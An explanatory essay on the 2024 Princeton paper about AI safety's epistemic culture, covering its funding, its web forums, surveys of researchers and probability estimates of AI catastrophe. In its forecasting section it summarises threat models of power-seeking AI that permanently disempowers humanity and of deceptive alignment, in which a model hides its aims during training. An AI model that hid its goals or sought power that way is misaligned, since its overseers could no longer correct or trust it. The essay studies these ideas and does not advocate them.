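# Klaudia Jaźwińska and co-authors on the epistemic culture of AI safety and its framing of risk

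## The paper and its claim that AI safety is one epistemic community

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in it worry most about a future system that escapes human control and kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's power to shape its own future. In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who all have ties to Princeton University, published a study of the people in the field, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They contend that anyone who wants to judge the community's claims about risk needs to understand how its members arrive at them.

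Suppose forty experts warn that AI could cause human extinction. A listener will give their number more weight if they reached that view separately than if they read the same books, met on the same web forums and took money from the same donors. But if they disagree about nearly everything else, their agreement on the danger means more, and a single label for all of them hides important differences.

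### The authors and the special issue

The five authors were colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Jaźwińska is a journalist as well as a researcher. Princeton CITP's profile *Klaudia Jaźwińska* lists her as an Emerging Scholar with master's degrees in media and communications and in computational and data journalism. She now works at Columbia University's Tow Center, where, according to Columbia Journalism Review, she studies the relationship between the journalism and technology industries. Ahmed wrote her doctorate at Berkeley and later moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In long interviews about the research, she gives opinions that go further than the joint text. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI come from AI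 safety. She says Jaźwińska increasingly thinks, from their more recent work, that readers who take such people to represent the consensus are getting a distorted picture.

The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the open-access journal First Monday. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both affiliated with the research institute Data & Society, edited the issue. In their *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

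That conviction shaped how the issue came together. Burrell told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she knew of many unpublished papers about power in AI, including one of her own that a conference had rejected. She asked around for more, and the contributors then reviewed one another's work, a process Metcalf called "supportive". The editors asked the contributors what earlier reviewers had objected to, and learned that some had found the papers too negative about the computing community or thought they generalized too much about people. Metcalf thought these objections were unfair to work based on historical and sociological evidence.

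This kind of mutual review can sharpen an argument, but it is poorly suited to catching an assumption that all the reviewers share. Burrell placed herself, a little tentatively, in the "AI ethics community", meaning researchers and advocates who emphasise documented, present-day harms of AI such as discrimination. Ahmed does not use that label for her own work. She and her co-authors note that commentators often set the AI ethics community in direct opposition to AI safety. The editors' account mentions no reviewer from AI safety, who would have been the most likely to ask whether the paper lumps too many people together.

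### The ideas and the money

According to Jaźwińska and her co-authors, a small set of connected ideas drew the community together. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its advice is practical, such as giving deworming medicine to children in Kenya because it may do more for their schooling than spending on schools. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a slightly better chance of a good future could outweigh large benefits today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who accept the longtermist argument rank such risks among the most important problems, and those who expect machines to surpass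 human intelligence rank AI among the most serious of these risks.

The words about lost potential widen the definition considerably. Daniel Filan, one of 17 specialists whom Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), imagined AI systems that run the economy and leave humans with Australia as a sort of wildlife preserve. Many in the field would count this as an existential catastrophe even though everyone survives. Émile Torres, a critic with a separate paper in the special issue, told Hendrix that the term misleads outsiders in another way. In the literature that Torres criticises, "humanity" includes post-human descendants, so the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not count as extinction, while a failure to re-engineer the species might count as a catastrophe. This is Torres's argument, and it is more hostile than the five authors' opening description.

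In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund, part of the exchange's philanthropic arm. Ahmed had noticed people with these interests for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix that they seemed tightly clustered and well placed to have influence, though not mainstream, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. Some of it went to computer science professors outside this group, who used grants to buy a semester free of teaching. She said they regarded the money as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

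FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund dissolved. Ahmed remembers asking her co-authors why the study would have been worth doing if the community had vanished by 2023. They answered that it would at least show how hype about AI can lead people to build careers on beliefs that few have examined. The community grew instead. This modestly supports the paper's thesis, since a group held together only by one man's money should have shrunk when the money went. But other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which brought the field much more public attention.

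### What the authors mean by a culture and a community

The argument rests on two concepts from the social sciences. One is epistemic culture, the practices, tools and norms by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*, which compared high-energy physics with molecular biology. Both fields did good science, but they had different ways of establishing that their work was sound. The physicists worked in enormous collaborations and spent much of their effort on understanding the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at the bench in small laboratories, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it until something worked.

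The classic account of epistemic communities comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Writing in 1992 about how experts influence international policy, Haas described networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. Ahmed and her co-authors, citing a 2022 work by Hendrik Schopmans, define an epistemic community more briefly as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of knowledge production. Their definition leaves out Haas's shared causal beliefs and policy project. Whether the people in AI safety count as an epistemic community depends partly on which definition one applies.

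With these concepts the authors ask how social, intellectual and organizational practices build the AI safety epistemic community and keep it going. They began with the money and the jobs. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast episode, Ahmed recalls that the team looked at the Future Fund to find out who did AI safety work, and early on at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a large job board. The paper then examines four sites:

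- online community-building, through web forums such as LessWrong and through career advice
- AI forecasting, which estimates when AI will reach given capabilities and how likely various outcomes are
- AI safety research, including work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend
- prize competitions, which offer money for new ideas or arguments

The paper opens with an imagined student whose path shows how the sites support one another. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Recruitment brings in people who produce research, and the research gives the next recruits something to read and a reason to join. In a companion project, the same researchers also interviewed people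 about their daily work on alignment. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP presents the two studies together.

The authors call their aim "a rich analytical description" and leave other communities largely aside. They describe the field between 2022 and early 2024. The design suits a study of how a community works, but it is a weaker test of whether there is only one. Researchers who look at forums, job boards and prizes will mostly find the people who use them, and will largely miss someone who works on dangerous AI behaviour in a university department and never visits LessWrong.

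The field's name doesn't settle who belongs to it either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the way AI safety researchers and organizations talk about their field is in tension with the natural idea that it includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That helps the five authors, because it suggests that membership depends on something besides subject matter. Ahmed's language has also become stronger. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a talk by her on AI safety and the "rise of epistemic monoculture", a phrase that implies much more uniformity than "overlapping communities" does.

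### How far the members agree

McLean's interviews are a useful check on the claim because they ran from March 2023 to February 2024, within the period the paper describes. The 17 respondents answered a standard list of questions about how human-level AI might arrive, how it might go wrong and what the field should do, and they disagreed on several basic points. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that does practically all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person.

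| Question | In favour | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble language models such as GPT-4? | 7 | 4 |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a convincing story of catastrophe? | 7 | 2 |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 | 1 |
| Should the field work for government regulation? | 7 | 2 |
| Is mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering neural networks) a promising direction? | 6 | 2 |

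The numbers do not add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every conversation. Some respondents' views differed widely. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and worried more about extreme inequality. Alex Turner thought the technical arguments behind calls for a pause in AI development were baseless, while three other respondents wanted to slow development.

McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which will have exaggerated the disagreement. Other features of the sample reduced it, since everyone took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential organisation that several respondents criticised. The interviews show that real disputes exist among people whom the five authors would count as members, but not how common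 each opinion is.

They also contain much that the authors could use. Eight respondents called the field too insular, and two of them said it needed more contact with academia, since much of its research appears only on its own forums. Four thought its members defer too readily to a few leading thinkers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities.

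AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, ran larger surveys in early 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio's joint write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds about 250 effective altruists who do not work on technical alignment. Respondents gave their own opinions and then guessed what their community as a whole believed.

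Effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and alignment researchers scored higher on individual liberty. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. As a group, they rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, yet they predicted that other members would put AI risk and existential risk first. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they mistakenly thought that most of their colleagues did.

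These results cast some doubt on the phrase "clearly defined shared values", though less than they might seem to. An effective altruist who prefers to fund malaria nets is not necessarily part of the AI safety epistemic community, and Ahmed acknowledged on Overthink that not everyone she interviewed identifies as an effective altruist or believes in longtermism. Perhaps more telling, many members believed in a consensus that their own answers did not support, and AE Studio noticed that funding followed this imagined consensus more closely than the real one. An observer who studied the forums and the grants could easily have formed the same impression. However, the sample is biased, because AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and so surveyed people who already shared the community's habit of reading those forums.

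The authors have a good reply to all this, which is that a group can share its methods and still dispute its conclusions. Physicists on rival experiments argue fiercely about a result but agree on what would settle it. AE Studio's figures give the reply some support. The alignment researchers predicted very accurately how their colleagues would rank lines of research, with evaluations and interpretability at the top and theoretical work at the bottom. People who do not belong to a common conversation would struggle to do that.

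The reply works best for the claim about an epistemic culture. Haas's stricter definition of a community requires agreement about causes and policy, so disagreements over whether a misaligned AI would take over and whether to pause both count against the paper's claim. Some of the disputes are also about method. Nine of McLean's respondents complained that the field relies too heavily on long, abstract arguments with little empirical content. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical research, arguing that no capable general-purpose models had existed to experiment on, but he too now thinks the best work is empirical. The field's standards seem to have been changing while the five authors were describing them.

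Better evidence would have to include outsiders. Neither McLean nor AE Studio put their questions about AI to AI ethics researchers or to machine-learning academics with no link to the forums, so it remains unknown whether people in AI safety differ less from one another than from these outsiders. A study could show all three groups the same contested forecast and ask what would change their minds. If AI safety has a single epistemic culture, its optimists and pessimists should ask for the same kind of evidence, while outsiders should ask for a different kind.

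Collaboration records offer another test of this claim, and sociologists have begun to use them. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026, maps who collaborates on AI safety publications and describes the field as a "space between fields", in which individuals with mixed credentials connect universities and companies. "One coherent community" is too strong if the network would break into separate pieces without a few dozen of these people, but accurate if common forums, donors and reading would still hold it together.

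## Web forums and career advice as places where knowledge is made

Much of AI safety researchers' shared reading comes from three linked websites. LessWrong began in 2009 as a forum about how to reason well and became a meeting place for people worried about AI. The team that runs it launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for researchers. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, covers topics ranging from malaria to AI and uses some of LessWrong's features. Ahmed and her co-authors treat these sites as part of how the community produces knowledge, because members post research there and build on each other's work.

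### Who may post and what gets seen

The Alignment Forum is the hardest of the three to enter. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post without review and could promote other people's work from LessWrong. A job in alignment did not guarantee membership, which usually came only after several members were excited about someone's work. Anyone else could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong immediately. Within three days, the moderators decided whether to add it to the Alignment Forum as well, and they gave rejected authors at least one sentence of explanation.

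The usual way into the Alignment Forum was through LessWrong. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) describes two scores for each user, general "karma", which is the net total of votes on a person's writing, and a second score that reflects karma from Alignment Forum members. The site automatically recommends people to the moderators if members often promote and upvote their posts. In practice, existing members largely choose the new ones. University departments also hire people their professors admire, but those people have usually had to satisfy referees at other institutions as well.

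Anyone may post on the EA Forum, but moderators check each newcomer's first post for spam and often move first posts off the front page for breaking the site's norms. After that, a post's position depends on its age and karma. Users can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one, and the weight of a strong vote grows roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma. They can also mark whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect its ranking, so they can upvote a comment they find useful but think is wrong.

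Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting the karma system*, objected to the weighting of votes. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen full posts but had a strong vote worth five points, which Arepo estimated was three to six times a beginner's. Arepo argued that the most active users tend to be the most committed, so giving their votes extra weight favours posts that already fit the group's opinions. Stefan Schubert replied that the gap should be even bigger, because the views of the best-informed users are worth more. Another user pointed out that one strong downvote could hide a new post from the front page. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that this rarely mattered there, since many of the most active voters look at the full list of posts and a negative score tends to attract attention.

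One participant suggested comparing the rankings with and without the weights, which would be a better test than any of these arguments. The weighting could explain AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe, because someone who infers the consensus from the top posts mostly learns what the people whose votes count most like.

### Comments in place of referees

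The Alignment Forum's founders chose this system over journals. They argued that immediate publication and shared rating of quality, which they called "peer review" in quotation marks, would suit a young field better. In the forum's first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four to five comments per post.

However, a referee agrees to read the whole paper, and an editor can hold it back until the author deals with the referee's objections. Commenters on a forum don't have to read the whole post and can't hold it back, so it stays up whether or not its author answers them. Posts on popular subjects also attract most of the scrutiny.

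A reader posted a link to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* on LessWrong, with its abstract and introduction. The post drew three comments, none of which discussed whether AI safety is one epistemic community. The first complained that the introduction was hard to read and its main point hard to find. The reader who had posted the link replied that they hadn't written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting abstracts.

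The complaint about the prose is fair, although the abstract states the thesis. One neglected link is also weak evidence of a closed community, particularly when no author was there to defend the argument. But it does limit the common defence that anyone may criticise the community on the forums, because members may ignore what critics post.

### From a forum post to a reading list

The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 with three series of posts, including "Embedded Agency" by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. The series describes the problems that arise for theories of rational choice because a real AI system is part of the world it acts on. Such a system is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and it can alter its own workings or build a successor. Standard theories of decision-making treat an agent as if it stood outside its world, as a chess player sits outside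 the board. In 2019 Garrabrant and Demski also released the series as a conventional paper, which made it easier for academics to cite.

By 2021 "Embedded Agency" was first on the forum's list of four introductory readings. One newcomer later wrote that they had found the illustrated version of the series a confusing introduction, and hadn't realised at first that anything beyond the four readings was important. Other users complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, and a maintainer agreed that it needed updating. So the choices of a few people at one website shaped what at least some recruits thought the field was.

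The forum gave the idea a very good start, but opinion later moved away from it. In a poll, 34 early users of the forum rated new theoretical work highest of any kind of content, at 4.4 out of 5. Six years later, the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey ranked theoretical work last. This shift would be surprising if the community's institutions simply reproduced its founders' views.

Forum posts also appear in academic bibliographies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, cite a 2022 LessWrong guide to AI safety and its neighbouring communities. Forum posts are a good source for a philosopher who wants to know how people in the field describe themselves, so citing one does not necessarily mean treating it as an established result.

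### How career advice feeds the forums

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose job board the researchers studied, compares the world's problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are. In the paper's opening sketch, forum discussions about doing the most good persuade a student to work on AI risk. A job board can then show such a student where to apply.

Some figures suggest that many people follow a similar path. A 2024 post listed in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* index reports in its title that the share of participants in a 2022 alignment course working on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 per cent. People who sign up for such a course may already be planning to change jobs, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the course. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three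 years. It also found that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had hired people who previously worked at 80,000 Hours and at funders linked to effective altruism.

The paper's critics and some of the community's own organisers share a worry about this path. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post for people who run such programmes, warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may even notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway. If this is common, it matters a great deal for how outsiders should count expert opinion, because the agreement of a hundred such recruits would add almost nothing to the evidence that AI is dangerous. The post does not estimate how often this happens.

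The sketch makes the step from forum to company look smoother than it is. In July 2024 a LessWrong post urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. It received 272 points and 71 comments, far more attention than the five authors' paper got. People who take such jobs may also find they can publish less. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, mostly to judge how they would look. The student in the sketch might still read the forums but lose much of the freedom to write for them.

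### Is the community insular?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the five authors' findings that AI safety researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation, work in close-knit networks, share jargon and risk an "epistemic monoculture". It proposes a code requiring researchers to document their claims and share their research materials publicly, so that outsiders could challenge them.

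Transformer has the most detailed reporting on the problem. The field's largest philanthropic backer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which the outlet discloses. Many researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where people at funders, non-profits and AI companies befriend and date one another. Alex Altair, who had recently been recruiting for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone already known than to vet a stranger from the internet.

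Close ties alone do not make research wrong. Academics in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, make the more telling complaint that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability neglect mainstream academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. A good outside referee would probably have caught the duplication.

Academics contributed to the separation too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk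 to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Hostile reviewers were not among the reasons they tended to give.

The need for speed is a better defence of the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A warning about a new model may be useless by the time a referee approves it. Machine-learning researchers in general now post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the reviewing, a practice that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned. The forums therefore look worse compared with ideal peer review than with peer review as it is practised. Still, the need for speed justifies posting a result before review but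 does not explain why an author would never submit it afterwards.

### Where safety research is published now

More AI safety research reaches conferences than the forums' prominence might suggest. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 count of 1,275 is incomplete because it leaves out two of the largest conferences. The papers were almost evenly split, with 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both.

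If AI safety is defined by its subject, these numbers show that it does not exist mainly on its own websites. They are weaker evidence about the community that the five authors describe. Roytburg and Miller identified papers by keywords and then filtered them with a language model, so their safety papers may include many by people who have never read LessWrong. They also left out preprints and forum posts, so their data cannot show what share of the forum community's research goes through peer review.

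Their study of co-authorship supports the charge that AI safety is insular, but it found that AI ethics is insular too. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Measured separately, the figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. By this measure, AI safety is a little more closed than AI ethics, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the criticism of the forums.

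Some insiders agree that forums cannot replace a journal. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who are founding a peer-reviewed journal, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that forums avoid the delays of academic publishing but generally lack its certification of quality and institutional legitimacy. They add that fashion and hype can draw attention away from work that deserves it. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's account of its contribution and weaknesses. The journal will initially focus on theoretical work, which often fits poorly at machine-learning conferences, partly because they lack suitable reviewers.

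Because of that gap, some forum authors have a better excuse than the excuses Krueger heard. But the editors plan to choose the journal's board from respected alignment researchers. The journal could make review more careful without making it much more independent, unless it also recruits referees who doubt the field's assumptions.

### Playing down ties to effective altruism

When Ahmed presented the research at Princeton, Molly Crockett, an academic in the audience, asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one expected of scientists who take tobacco money. Speaking for herself in the interview with Hendrix, Ahmed said the community had "a hard opposite". She said that she and some of her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another, in her paraphrase, "Let's just not mention that this is related to EA."

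She named no post, author or date, and did not say how many cases they had found. Her account is credible as a report of something the researchers saw, but it can't support a claim about what the community normally does. It also treats two different kinds of omission as the same. A scientist who hides a funder keeps readers from learning about a possible conflict of interest, as in the tobacco case. Someone who leaves out a link to a movement may want to avoid its bad reputation after the collapse of FTX, or may not feel part of it.

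Even those who raise the subject of funding openly do not always name their funders. Transformer names its main funder in an article that criticises the field's donors, whereas Riedel and MacKinlay warn that philanthropic funders will influence their journal but do not name them. Ahmed's accusation should be easier to check than most claims about a community's private habits, because the forums have years of dated, public discussions. A researcher could search them for advice to hide a connection, count how often other users objected, and check whether the resulting papers and websites named their funders.

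## Probability estimates, forecasts and prizes

People in AI safety often put a number on their worries, such as P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists forecasting and prizes among the ways the community develops and passes on its ideas. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the five authors observed forecasting platforms as well as forums. They want to know how the community turns shared moral claims into technical work and policy advice. Probabilities can help with that step because funders and officials can use them directly in calculating what to fund or forbid.

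An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of thousands of fires. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so P(doom) has to be a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. Bets give this idea a definite meaning. Someone who thinks an event has a 5 per cent chance should regard $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. To be consistent, that person must also give a 95 per cent chance to it not happening, but someone else can give the event a 50 per cent chance and be just as consistent.

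### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually check such beliefs against events with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80 per cent, reporting that figure gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming to be certain of rain gives 0.20.

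A score also depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so it is more useful to compare forecasters with each other. Metaculus, a forecasting website with thousands of active users, publishes the median of their answers and a second figure that gives more weight to users with good records.

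None of this works for P(doom). Suppose one person gives AI a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and another gives it 10 per cent. If humanity survives, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent scores, and nobody can tell whether the second person was wrong or the world was lucky. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to calculate the scores. Either way, the answer comes long after governments and companies have had to act. Betting has the same problem. One contributor to *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* asks why anyone would bet money on extinction when they could never collect, and has seen people bet against it because they would be dead if they were wrong.

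### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Forecasters whose predictions can't be scored can still show their reasoning. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy (the funder now called Coefficient Giving), did this in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The report divides one kind of catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier claims are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six claims are true.

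| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
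| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who thinks that safe systems will be harder to build and that humanity will be worse at recovering from its mistakes might raise both 40 per cent estimates to 60, which gives an answer of 11.6 per cent. A more hopeful reader who lowers them both to 20 gets 1.3 per cent. These answers differ by a factor of nine because the readers disagree about two things that nobody knows how to measure.

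Carlsmith reported that trying low and high values for the claims gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and that the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". By May 2022 that estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

A longer chain of claims also tends to give a lower answer, because people hesitate to call any claim nearly certain. Ten claims at 90 per cent each multiply to only 35 per cent. Carlsmith reworked the argument into three claims and again got about 5 per cent, but admitted that this was a weak check because he had spent so much time thinking in terms of six. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that the report considers how the world might fall into catastrophe, when it could have considered how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second approach might make safety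 look like the outcome that needs many things to go right. Carlsmith accepts that the product is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the six claims is false. On the other hand, a single overall guess can hide how many things must go wrong together.

The friends and colleagues with whom Carlsmith most often discusses AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, which Carlsmith expects to distort the estimate in ways that are hard to correct. The 65 per cent at the top of the table also draws partly on earlier investigations at Open Philanthropy. If a colleague reads Carlsmith's report and then gives a P(doom) of 10 per cent, that estimate and Carlsmith's are not two fully independent expert opinions.

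### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes to people who could change its probability estimates about AI. Beckstead explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million and that the competition would stay open for three months. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* lists the propositions whose probabilities the fund was estimating. Two were about whether anyone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2043 and by 2100. The third was that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and then go extinct or lose much of its potential.

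Events decide who wins an ordinary forecasting contest, but no event would settle these questions in time, so the fund offered prizes to entrants who persuaded it. Critics could enter by arguing that the danger was much smaller than the fund believed. But entrants had to persuade the same people who had chosen the starting figures and controlled the money. The fund partly addressed this by also offering prizes for work that informed a panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-term questions. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, was to choose the panel.

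After FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who no longer worked there, added a note to the announcement. He wrote that the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes and encouraged entrants to try Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest drew 135 entries and produced six winners. Several winning essays argued for less alarm. One inferred from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims during training, below 1 per cent by default. These choices are evidence that such prizes do not only reward agreement, though an essay can win without affecting any grants.

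Some people inside the AI safety community think funders' estimates have mattered a great deal. The LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* claims that funding was controlled by badly reasoned estimates, held by Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism, of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause catastrophe. Its author invited readers to prove the claim wrong. If the claim is right, people inside AI safety share the five authors' concern about influence, including people who think the funders were too relaxed.

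### A tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring such estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in particular risks. According to FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

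The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and Longterm Wiki has the figures for extinction caused by AI. In these results, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
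| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate hardly narrowed the difference. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Some of them later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory, and described a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

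In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the two sides a better chance to talk. It asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work together to find the questions, with answers due by 2030, that would most change their beliefs. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other, so the format of the first tournament can't fully explain the disagreement.

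In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from a general outlook on danger. Social ties may matter too. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, but worry about extinction is also a reason to attend, so it's unclear from these figures which came first. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme risks.

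Wording can matter even more. When FRI surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but as another commenter replied, a much smaller effect could still greatly change the experts' 3 per cent estimate.

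### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

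| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' forecast of the Olympiad result has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

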